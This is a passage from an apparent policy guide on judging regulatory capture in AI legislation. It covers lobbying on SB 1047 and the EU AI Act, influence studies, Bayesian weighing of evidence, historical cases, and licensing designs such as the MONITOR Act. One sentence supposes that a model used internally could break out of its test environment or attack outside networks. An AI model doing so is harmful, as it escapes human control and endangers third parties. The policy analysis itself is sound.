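Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were, an argument Anthropic's letters had not made. He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the successor bill, SB 53. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic had asked for and failed to get in 2024. That doesn't prove the company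 obtained it, but an analyst who stopped at the veto would have recorded the request as unsuccessful.

### Two European cases

In June 2023, Time magazine reported on documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. They showed that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. In a paper it sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave their developers a separate, shorter list of duties.

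The request came first and the text matches it, which is stronger evidence of influence than a record of meetings alone. But Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and the Act had classified systems by their use since the Commission's first proposal, so OpenAI was asking legislators to keep their original design. Whether that weakened the rule depends on the hazard. Someone who uses a model to screen job applicants can check its decisions for bias, but can do nothing to stop the same model from helping a stranger make a weapon. Only the developer can do much about that, so the contents of the separate list of duties matter more than whether the model was called high-risk.

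The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, has an unusually open drafting history. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, invited comments from about a thousand participants and published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the experts, which civil society groups complained about.

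Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, write that each stage diluted the code until its protections for human rights were optional. They rely on an article by three critics of the draft, so the claim is best checked against the published versions. The third draft did move risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, to a list that developers did not have to consider. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control stayed on the compulsory list. For someone worried about discrimination, the change broke the chain at question 4 in Step 1, because a company could comply without doing anything new. The change did not affect the chain for biological weapons. Industry pressure may explain it, or the drafters may have believed that the code should concentrate on catastrophes.

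### Research on influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about industry influence. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. The experts worried mainly about weak, missing or lopsided regulation. Their views date from before any American state had a law on frontier models, but the study is still useful as a list of places to look for influence. Comparing drafts won't reveal successful agenda-setting, because a duty that companies persuade officials never to propose won't appear in any draft.

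Birhane and colleagues drew up a longer list of 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and political donations to hype about the technology, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. These are tactics that journalists reported, and many fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. For example, a private meeting counts whether or not any rule changed afterwards.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had collected because they concerned capture, but in only 3% of the 75 that came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but such frequent disagreement means the boundaries between categories are unclear. Birhane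 and colleagues acknowledge possible sampling bias and say their results do not show whether the tactics affected regulation. The list works well as a set of prompts for an analyst, but the total does not measure how captured AI policy is.

Tran and colleagues tested for information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by overwhelming officials with technical material. They extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. If information capture were happening through comments, businesses should have cited the most evidence. But for comments of the same length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

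The study covers only public comments, and a company with good access to officials may not bother to write a careful one. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so some of the industry's evidence may come through them. Tran and colleagues also could not tell what effect any comment had, because many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule.

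An agency's citation of a comment is weak evidence that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love attributes this to agencies citing comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court. An analyst who finds a company's name in a rule's preamble should still check whether the rule itself changed.

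### A trip to Austin

In May 2026, a non-profit funded by the technology industry flew a dozen congressional staff to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after they returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would require large developers to have safety audits twice a year and would stop states from passing new AI regulations for three years. The non-profit's parent organisation, a trade association that had lobbied for blocking state AI laws, praised the bill. Shaw (2026) reported all this in June in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*.

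The trip is good evidence of access, but its timing makes it a less likely source of the bill. The draft is 269 pages long, and nobody writes that much legislation in four days. The industry and many Republicans had also wanted preemption for at least a year. To show influence, an analyst would need a version from before the trip and a clause that changed afterwards in a way the hosts had asked for. The draft was published for discussion, so later versions may be more revealing, and the staff who went to Austin may help write them.

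### Why authorship is not a verdict

Regulators can't avoid learning from the companies they regulate. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites law professor Gary Marchant's point that agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies fully, which is one reason they turn to industry experts for guidance. Dickinson treats this as an argument for passing fewer laws about technology. For the same reason, almost any competent AI bill is likely to include a company's suggestions.

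Some of those suggestions will be sound. In its July letter, Anthropic warned that SB 1047 could be read as forbidding outsiders to test a model until someone had tested it. Such a ban would not serve safety, and a company that arranges these tests is well placed to notice the problem. The final text exempts a developer that is only training or evaluating a model from the duties that come before its use or release.

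One way to judge such a clause fairly is to have someone take it through Steps 1 to 3 without knowing who proposed it. The analyst adds the author's name only afterwards, to help decide where to look again. A company's claims of expertise need the most support on penalties, liability and deadlines, where its interests are most likely to differ from the public's. Anthropic said its experience of releasing models showed that a 72-hour deadline would distract people responding to an incident. That may be right, and legislators could have checked by asking for the timelines of past incidents.

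## Step 5: Weigh the evidence and reach a verdict

By this point an analyst may know that a rule does little about its hazard, that it costs a challenger fifty times as large a share of revenue as it costs the leader, and that the leader asked for the clause responsible. These findings are good reason to suspect capture, but a rule can end up this way without anyone shaping it to favour the leader, so the analyst still has to work out how much each finding proves.

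### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

- an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- intentional action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

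An account of the public interest should be specific enough to dispute. "AI rules should serve the public" is too vague, because no fact could contradict it. A more useful account is "A rule on biological weapons should make an attack less likely without shutting out developers whose models can't help with one." In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by what Congress wrote into law. That works for an agency that neglects its duties under a statute, but not for a bill, where the complaint is that the industry wrote it.

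To show that lobbying shifted a rule, the analyst needs to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to impose billions of dollars in costs instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the stricter rule but worse off than with no rule. If the stricter rule would have cost far more than it was worth, the public may have gained too.

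It is easy to read too much into evidence of intent. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the matter. Checking the prediction requires looking at what the commission did. A leaked strategy memo from an AI company would have the same limitation.

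Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, doesn't clearly meet the standard. Carpenter and Moss consider it probably the closest American case, but they find it hard to prove how far the airlines' own actions caused the board's decisions. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. That choice is reasonable for scholars, but a legislator who has to vote next month can't wait for proof and needs an estimate of how likely capture is.

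### How large firms gain without capture

Stigler thought one could deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects, so that if large firms gain from a rule, it was intended to benefit them. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, tested this reasoning with a mathematical model of a regulator that approves new drugs. In the basic version, large, established firms benefit more than others even though no firm has any political influence.

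Each drug in the model has a true level of danger, which the regulator can only estimate from clinical trials. Its uncertainty after t years of trials is:

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

Here s is the regulator's uncertainty before the trials begin, and σ² measures how noisy the trial results are. Approving a dangerous drug would permanently damage the regulator's reputation, so it waits until the estimated danger falls below a limit. The limit is stricter while the regulator is still very uncertain, because waiting would teach it more. Patients who want the drug press the regulator to hurry.

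Some of a drug's danger comes from how carefully the firm works, and the regulator learns about this from the firm's earlier drugs. Suppose that differences between drugs contribute 1 unit of uncertainty and differences between firms contribute another. For a firm the regulator has never dealt with, s is 2. For a firm with four approved drugs, the second unit shrinks to a fifth, so s is 1.2. If σ² is 1, the new firm needs four months of trials, a third of a year, to reach the point where the established firm begins:

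1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 1.2

So when both firms' drugs win approval, the established firm can expect to wait less. This can hold even if that firm's safety record is somewhat worse than average, as long as the review is short.

The first drug for a disease has an advantage too, because patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for another. If the first drug cures 40% of patients, an equally good second drug can cure only 40% of the remaining 60%, or 24% of all patients. Ignoring drugs still in development, the second drug would have to cure two-thirds of patients to create as much pressure for approval as the first. Large firms tend to enter new markets earlier, so they are more likely to benefit.

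Carpenter also suggests ways to tell his explanation from capture. If large firms benefit from familiarity, much of their advantage should disappear when researchers compare large and small firms that have submitted the same number of drugs. On his account, the advantage of being first should also depend on how well organised the patients are, whereas a capture theorist would expect it to depend on the producers.

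The model starts with an approval law already in place, so it can't show whether companies lobbied for that law to keep rivals out. The advantage harms entrants whatever its cause, so an analyst should include it in the verdict on incumbent advantage and look elsewhere for evidence of capture.

In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had met it, and he presumed that they valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter warns against this kind of conclusion. He and Moss reply that rules also last because of inertia, because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public likes them. The firms' silence is about as likely under any of these explanations, so it gives little reason to prefer one.

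### Combining clues by likelihood

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, makes this reasoning exact:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a clue if the charge is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the charge is false. A ratio near 1 means the clue should hardly change anyone's mind.

In this invented example, a leading AI developer is accused of shifting a bill away from the public interest and toward its own. The analyst starts with a 20% chance that the accusation is true, or odds of 1 to 4.

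| Clue | Chance if the charge is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer supports the bill | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 24% |
| The sponsors rejected an equally protective design that would deter fewer entrants, and gave no reason | 40% | 10% | 4 | 56% |
| Legislators refused most of the developer's other requests | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 38% |

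The developer's support is weak evidence that the bill favours it, because the developer might well support a sound bill too. It may already do what the bill requires, prefer one national law to fifty state laws, or fear the hazard. The rejected design is stronger evidence, because sponsors who didn't want to favour the developer would seldom choose a rule that fails the dominance test from Step 2.

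The sponsors may still have had a good reason for rejecting the other design. If they can show that nobody could have enforced it, the rejection is no longer evidence of their motive, and the final probability drops to about 14%. An analyst should therefore ask for their reasons before counting the rejection against them.

It is easy to count the same clue several times. If a company issues five press releases in favour of a bill, they are one piece of evidence that the company supports it. Someone who treated them as five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, would raise the probability from 20% to 43% despite learning nothing new after the first.

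The starting probability is harder to defend than the ratios, and it depends partly on how serious the charge is. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are subject to some undue influence, but that few are so badly captured that the public would be better off without them. Engstrom's *Corralling Capture* goes further and finds little solid evidence that classic capture exists at all, since well-organised industries often lose.

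Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety rules are especially exposed to capture. This is plausible, because a few companies hold most of the technical knowledge and the public can't easily tell whether a rule against rare catastrophes is working. But Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who found that when a subject is very complex, regulators pursuing the public interest may still seem to favour an industry because they need its information. An AI rule that follows a company's advice is therefore weaker evidence of capture than a similar rule on a simpler subject would be, even if capture is more common in AI.

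It makes sense to try several starting probabilities. The three clues in the table have a combined ratio of 2.5, which would move a reader from 10% to 22%, or from 50% to 71%, even if both readers agree about every clue. If the analyst reports the combined ratio, each reader can calculate a result from their own starting probability.

Raising the probability from 20% to 90% would take a combined likelihood ratio of 36. Letters of support and campaign donations will rarely produce a ratio that high. A memo in which the company says it wants a particular clause to keep out rivals might, if the clause then appears in the bill and nobody else had asked for it.

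### Weak and strong capture

Someone who has established capture still has to decide what to do about the rule. Moss and Carpenter propose a test based on four quantities. B is the rule's benefits, K is its costs, C is the loss that capture causes, and η (eta) is a cutoff, the smallest net benefit that makes the rule worth choosing over something else. Capture is strong if:

B − K − C < η

Otherwise it is weak. In the invented cases below, amounts are in millions of dollars a year and the cutoff is 100, which might be the net benefit of the best alternative.

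| Rule | B | K | C | B − K − C | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rule | 900 | 400 | 250 | 250 | Weak |
| The same rule, more distorted | 900 | 400 | 450 | 50 | Strong |
| Very valuable rule | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Weak |
| Marginal rule | 520 | 400 | 30 | 90 | Strong |

If capture is weak, legislators should repair the rule. The audit rule has lost half its net benefit to capture, but repealing it would lose the $250 million a year it still provides. Removing the distortion could recover up to $250 million more a year. The more distorted version is worth less than the best alternative, so if legislators can't fix it, they should replace it, or repeal it if the best alternative is no rule.

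The cutoff can change the verdict. A cutoff of zero compares the rule with having no rule, so the more distorted version would count as weakly captured because it still does $50 million of good. Anyone who calls capture strong should therefore name the alternative they are comparing the rule with.

"Strong" also doesn't measure how powerful the industry was. Lobbyists cost the public $2 billion a year by distorting the very valuable rule, yet that rule is still well worth keeping. The marginal rule was worth so little to begin with that even a small distortion makes it not worth keeping.

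For AI rules, B will usually be the hardest number to estimate, so the break-even analysis from Step 2 is useful again. The more distorted audit rule meets the cutoff if its benefits are at least $950 million a year.

If companies have weakened a regulator until it is useless, Moss and Carpenter recommend replacing it with one that works, so strong capture does not always call for less regulation. France replaced its medicines regulator after the scandal over the drug Mediator, and the US Interior Department replaced its Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Some Minerals Management Service officials took bribes and gifts from the oil industry, but Moss and Carpenter note that voters and elected politicians had also pushed the agency to favour production, so capture by industry may not fully explain its behaviour.

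Repeal has worked well for some older rules. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach credits capture theory with helping to end American controls on airlines, trucking and long-distance telephone calls, and reports a consensus that the public benefited. Those controls mostly restricted competition, so the public lost little protection when they ended. But repealing an AI safety rule might remove both a barrier to entry and a real safeguard.

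### Radio, tobacco and ozone

In 1927 the new Federal Radio Commission decided not to widen the broadcast band. A wider band would have made room for more stations, so the decision protected existing ones from competition, and scholars long treated it as a classic case of regulatory capture. A Clemson University economics blog gives this account, saying the big commercial stations saw licensing as a way to block new competitors and keep the band from growing.

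Moss and Lackow (2008), in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, searched the records for evidence for and against this account. They found that every major interest group had publicly opposed a wider band, and that the broadcasters were divided. Wallach summarises the groups' reasons from a later version of the research. Engineers expected interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to give up frequencies. Some of the strongest support for a wider band came from broadcasters.

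If broadcasters had captured the commission to keep out rivals, we would expect them to have argued for the same thing. They were divided, which is evidence against capture, and the opposition from everyone else gives the commission another reason for its decision. *Capturing History* (Decker and Moss, 2014) explains that mistaken accounts of capture survive because historians infer a motive from the theory of capture, and economists then cite the resulting history as support for the theory.

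The new evidence also has limits. Broadcasters could have lobbied in private, and people who might have started or enjoyed the missing stations had no organisation to speak for them. A wide coalition can also be wrong about the public interest. Moss and Lackow undermine the claim that broadcasters caused the decision, which is enough to defeat the charge of capture, but they don't show that the decision was good.

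The economist Thomas Hazlett argued that the 1927 radio law was meant to create valuable privileges for licence holders. In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (2014), he treats Congress's re-enactment of the full law in 1934 as key evidence of what it had intended. The re-enactment does suggest that Congress was content with the results. But Congress might have been equally content if it thought the law served listeners, so the re-enactment alone does little to show which explanation is right.

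The tobacco case is harder to dismiss. A 2009 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco products. Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, had lobbied hard for it, and its largest competitors opposed it. The law restricted advertising, which new brands need more than established ones like Marlboro. It also required the agency's authorisation for new products but let products already on the market by February 2007 stay. Wallach finds it easy to believe that Philip Morris mainly wanted to keep out new competitors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote about the law in Carpenter and Moss's book, found that explanation hard to support.

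Philip Morris's support is weak evidence by itself, because leading health groups also wanted the law. Its competitors' opposition is more informative. A law that hurt all cigarette makers equally would probably have united them, so the split suggests that the competitors expected Philip Morris, the market leader, to do better than the rest. That is good evidence of incumbent advantage, but capture also requires a clause that served Philip Morris at the public's expense. The best candidate is the different treatment of old and new products, since it could delay a less harmful product while ordinary cigarettes stayed on sale. But a legislator worried about new ways to addict teenagers might have written the same clause without help from Philip Morris.

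Even if Philip Morris obtained that clause for its own benefit, the capture was probably weak. Smoking kills so many Americans that a law that reduced it even slightly would have large benefits. The right response would be to repair the clause by making it easier to approve products shown to be less harmful.

DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It resisted controls for years, then called for an international limit in 1986, a year before governments agreed to one in the Montreal Protocol. DuPont was developing substitutes that cost more than CFCs, and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. It therefore had an obvious commercial motive to support a limit, and it acted on that motive.

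The charge of capture fails anyway, because the protocol didn't move policy away from the public interest. It fit the risk very closely by limiting the chemicals that did the damage, and the ozone layer is recovering. There is a stronger case for capture in how the United States carried out the protocol. It gave production allowances to companies that already made CFCs, and these companies stood to profit as supplies shrank and prices rose. Congress began taxing the chemicals in 1990, which let the government collect some of that profit without loosening the limit. The tax was the kind of repair recommended under the welfare test, and it didn't require proof of DuPont's motives.

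### When people disagree about the public interest

Wallach mainly objects that accusations of capture often hide an ordinary political disagreement. Calling an agency captured lets the accuser avoid explaining why its policy is bad and dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a tool of the industry. He would prefer critics to "criticize policy positions on their merits".

Wallach finds examples in Carpenter and Moss's own book. One contributor, Susan Webb Yackee, infers capture at the Department of Transportation from the industry's heavy and consistent influence on its rules. Wallach replies that she never says what the public interest required, so her data can't show whether the industry captured the department or won its arguments fairly. Cuéllar treats resistance to the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a sign of capture. Wallach points out that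 every former chief counsel of the agency opposed the attempt, and that the law the agency relied on would seemingly have forced it to ban tobacco. People could object to that without caring about tobacco companies' profits.

The requirement to state a contestable account of the public interest is a partial answer, and Wallach's examples show what happens when people skip it. But others may not accept the account. Suppose a leading developer persuades legislators to add a two-month safety review to a bill. Even if they agree on every fact in the case, someone who cares most about preventing catastrophes may call this good advice, while someone who cares most about cheap, widely available AI may call it capture.

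An analyst can handle this disagreement by judging the clause separately under each account. If the clause fails under both, the disagreement doesn't affect the verdict. If it fails under only one, the verdict is that the two sides want different things, and calling the clause "capture" would only add an accusation of bad faith.

Wallach's objection is weaker against the verdicts on fit and incumbent advantage, since an analyst can reach both without judging anyone's motives. Those two verdicts are often enough to decide how to amend a bill. A finding of capture is most useful for predicting what will happen next, because a company that shaped the bill in its favour will probably try to influence how the agency applies it. Engstrom worries more about capture in an agency's small decisions, such as whether to bring a case, than in its formal rules, because the small decisions are harder for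 outsiders to see. If an analyst suspects capture, one sensible amendment is to require the agency to publish those decisions and its reasons.

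## Applying the steps to licensing

People use the word "licensing" for three different powers, and a bill can contain any one of them without the others.

A developer licence covers the company. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one in 2023. The framework published by Blumenthal's office would require companies building sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body. To keep their licences, they would have to manage risks, test models before release, look after their data properly and report harmful incidents. The body would inspect the company, much as a bank supervisor does, without ruling on each model.

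Model approval covers the product, so a company needs the government's consent for every new model, however good the company's record is. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December 2026, would work this way.

A blocking power lets a company release its model unless the government stops it. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the order to come from a court.

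Approval laws and blocking laws differ most when the agency does nothing. A model that needs approval stays off the market, while a model the agency only has the power to block can go on sale. An understaffed agency therefore hurts developers under an approval law and may endanger the public under a blocking law.

### Harm that a penalty comes too late to prevent

A fine or a lawsuit makes a company careful only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a release adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $20 million. If the release earned it $100 million, its owners would expect to profit, even though the expected harm to the public would be ten times what the release earned.

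The gap matters most when nobody can undo the harm. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. The copies will still work even if a court later bankrupts the company.

A model can also cause harm before release, while the company is using it internally. A company may spend months using a new model to write software and run experiments, and during that time the model could break out of its test environment or attack someone else's network. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about such incidents and asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

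| Power | Can it stop a release of dangerous weights? | Can it stop harm from internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | Only indirectly, through conditions such as testing before release | Yes, if the conditions cover training and internal use |
| Approval of each model | Yes, if the tests reveal the danger | No, unless the company needs approval before using the model itself |
| Blocking power | Yes, if the government learns of the danger in time | Only if it covers unreleased models and someone reports the problem |
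| Penalty afterwards | No, though the threat may deter some companies | No, though the threat may deter some companies |

For harms that a company can reverse or pay for, such as a chatbot's bad tax advice, penalties are enough and licensing adds little except delay.

### From Altman's testimony to the MONITOR Act

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing models above a capability threshold. He suggested a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted rules for risky uses of AI instead.

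Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, several of whom worked for leading AI developers, made the fuller case two months later in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread quickly once released or stolen. If so, a regulator that waits for harm will often act too late. They proposed safety standards, reporting to the government and ways to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option. A licence might be required for deployment or, more strictly, for development. They thought this could be excessive for the models of 2023 but might be justified if later ones threatened public safety on a large scale.

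Guha and colleagues thought licensing failed both feasibility tests from Step 1, because engineers had no agreed way to show that a model was safe and the government lacked expert staff. They also worried that licences would concentrate the industry in a few companies. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes the same objection to the more recent plans, warning that a licensing regime can become a lasting barrier that protects incumbents from competition.

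The Trump administration rejected licensing in writing, then came close to practising it. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to set a classified threshold for hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they planned to share it with other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises mandatory licensing.

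Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, the rules on who abroad may receive sensitive technology, to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* says the company had to deny foreign nationals access to the models even inside the United States. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) carries reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department relaxed the controls at the end of June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported Fable 5's return on 1 July.

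While Anthropic's models were down, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Altman called this "bad news" in a post on X. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days later. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight.

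*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, now before Congress or in draft, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Only MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use.

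### What would the licensor test?

Where the hazard is the publication of dangerous weights, approval before release easily passes the first two questions of Step 1, because it controls the act that causes the harm. Question 4 is harder, because the agency has to turn test results into a yes or a no. The standard it uses will determine how much protection the licence gives and who finds it hardest to get.

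No test can prove that a model is safe, though a law might require the developer to do so. If testers try 3,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and never succeed, they can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Even this assumes that the testers are as skilled and persistent as the people who would misuse the model. A model with a hundred million users will face many more attempts, some by people with better ideas than the testers.

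A more realistic standard is the one from Step 1, whether the model gives people materially more help than they could get elsewhere. Testers can measure this by giving one group the model and another group only search engines and older models. The standard also helps entrants, because a challenger's model adds little danger if the leader already sells an equally capable one. But each mistake loosens the standard, because once the agency has approved one model that helps people make weapons, the next such model looks harmless by comparison.

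The agency could instead check the developer's procedures. Such a process standard is the easiest to write and the easiest to meet without making anything safer, and it favours companies with large compliance departments.

A licensor would probably need to use the second standard and fix the comparison to tools available on a particular date. It would also have to accept that a pass means only that testers tried hard and found nothing. Such testing can still be worth having, because catching half of the dangerous models before anyone publishes their weights prevents harm that no later penalty could undo.

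The 2026 framework addresses both irreversible hazards poorly. It excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though nobody can recall weights once they are published. It also encourages companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The framework would limit employees' access during the review, but by then they may have been using the model for months. Because the threshold is based on hacking ability, a model that helped people make biological weapons but was poor at hacking could fall outside the framework.

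If MONITOR required approval only for public release, it too would not cover internal use. Its sponsors could fix this by defining "release" to include a company's own use beyond a small test team.

### Designs that wait without requiring a yes

The best alternative to compare with an approval requirement may be a waiting period. American merger law has used one since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. An AI developer could likewise submit its test results and release the model after 30 days if the agency raised no objection.

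With enough staff, an agency could run the same tests and stop the same models whether the law required approval or only a waiting period. The waiting period would then be the better design, because it would give about the same protection and deter fewer entrants, who would know when the wait would end. But if the agency is short of staff, untested models could launch when the waiting period ends, whereas an approval rule would hold them back. The choice therefore depends on how far Congress can be trusted to fund the agency. Sponsors who cite poor funding as a reason to require approval should explain how applicants would ever get an answer.

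SAFE is the stronger design against harm from internal use, because government evaluators would test models before the company used them. It depends more on government expertise than MONITOR, which relies on independent verification organisations. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

### Delay for a leader and a challenger

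As Step 3 explained, delay can cost a developer more than the paperwork. While a model is under review, the company loses the difference between what it would earn with the new model and what it earns without it:

Revenue lost = months of delay × (monthly revenue with the new model − monthly revenue without it)

The leader and the challenger from Step 3 have annual revenues of $30 billion and $600 million. In this invented example, the leader's new model is a modest improvement, while the challenger's would let it catch up.

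| Company | Monthly revenue without the new model | Monthly revenue with it | Lost in a one-month review | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $2.5 billion | $2.75 billion | $250 million | 0.83% |
| Challenger | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million | 8.3% |

The leader loses five times as much money, but the challenger loses ten times the share of its revenue.

Review length matters more in AI than in most industries because models go out of date quickly. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day review takes about 17% of that time. The May draft of Trump's order allowed up to 90 days, or half. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days, or about 8%.

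These figures assume that both companies need approval. The administration's framework covers only state-of-the-art models and will probably leave out many companies with less advanced ones. If so, the approval process delays only the leader.

Exemptions for existing models need the same attention. Suppose a law requires approval for every model above a fixed level of capability but exempts those already on sale. A challenger that matches the leader's current model a year later must then wait for permission to sell something the leader sells freely. The exemption creates a barrier with no safety justification, since the two models are equally dangerous. A threshold that rises with the frontier would spare the challenger this wait, but it would also exempt dangerous models from review merely because more capable ones exist.

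Legislators can avoid both problems by basing the threshold on the hazard and reviewing existing models as well as new ones, so that incumbents and new entrants face the same test. Existing models could stay on sale during the review unless testing reveals a serious danger.

### Who asked for approval?

People who claim that licensing was the incumbents' idea usually cite Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he asked for it while his company led the market. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. OpenAI had more serious competitors by then, so if it had wanted licensing to keep out rivals, it should have wanted it more than before. His reversal may only reflect a change of government, but it weakens the claim. In June 2026 OpenAI said that the kind of government access applied to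 GPT-5.6 should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

During the export-control episode, Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In that statement, it did not ask for mandatory approval of every model. Amodei's wish for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration comes closer to licensing, but he asked for the agency to have the power to block a release.

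Schiff did take one idea from the companies. In September, he welcomed their calls for regulation and called independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He also wrote that private technology companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Companies therefore influenced the debate that led to his bill, but that doesn't show they shaped its approval requirement.

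The order's review period fell from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the signed version. Some of the industry had asked for a larger cut. The change gives testers less time and saves every covered developer money, so if it came from lobbying, it was a small step towards corrosive capture.

The exclusion of open models is more consequential. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings on the framework. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met the president and the commerce secretary the week before. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run such models, so it had a motive and good access. The administration may have wanted the exclusion anyway. Outsiders cannot compare drafts, because the White House has kept the framework secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it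 was still unpublished in October.

### Airlines and new drugs

American history has examples of a licence that mostly protected incumbents and of one that mostly protected the public.

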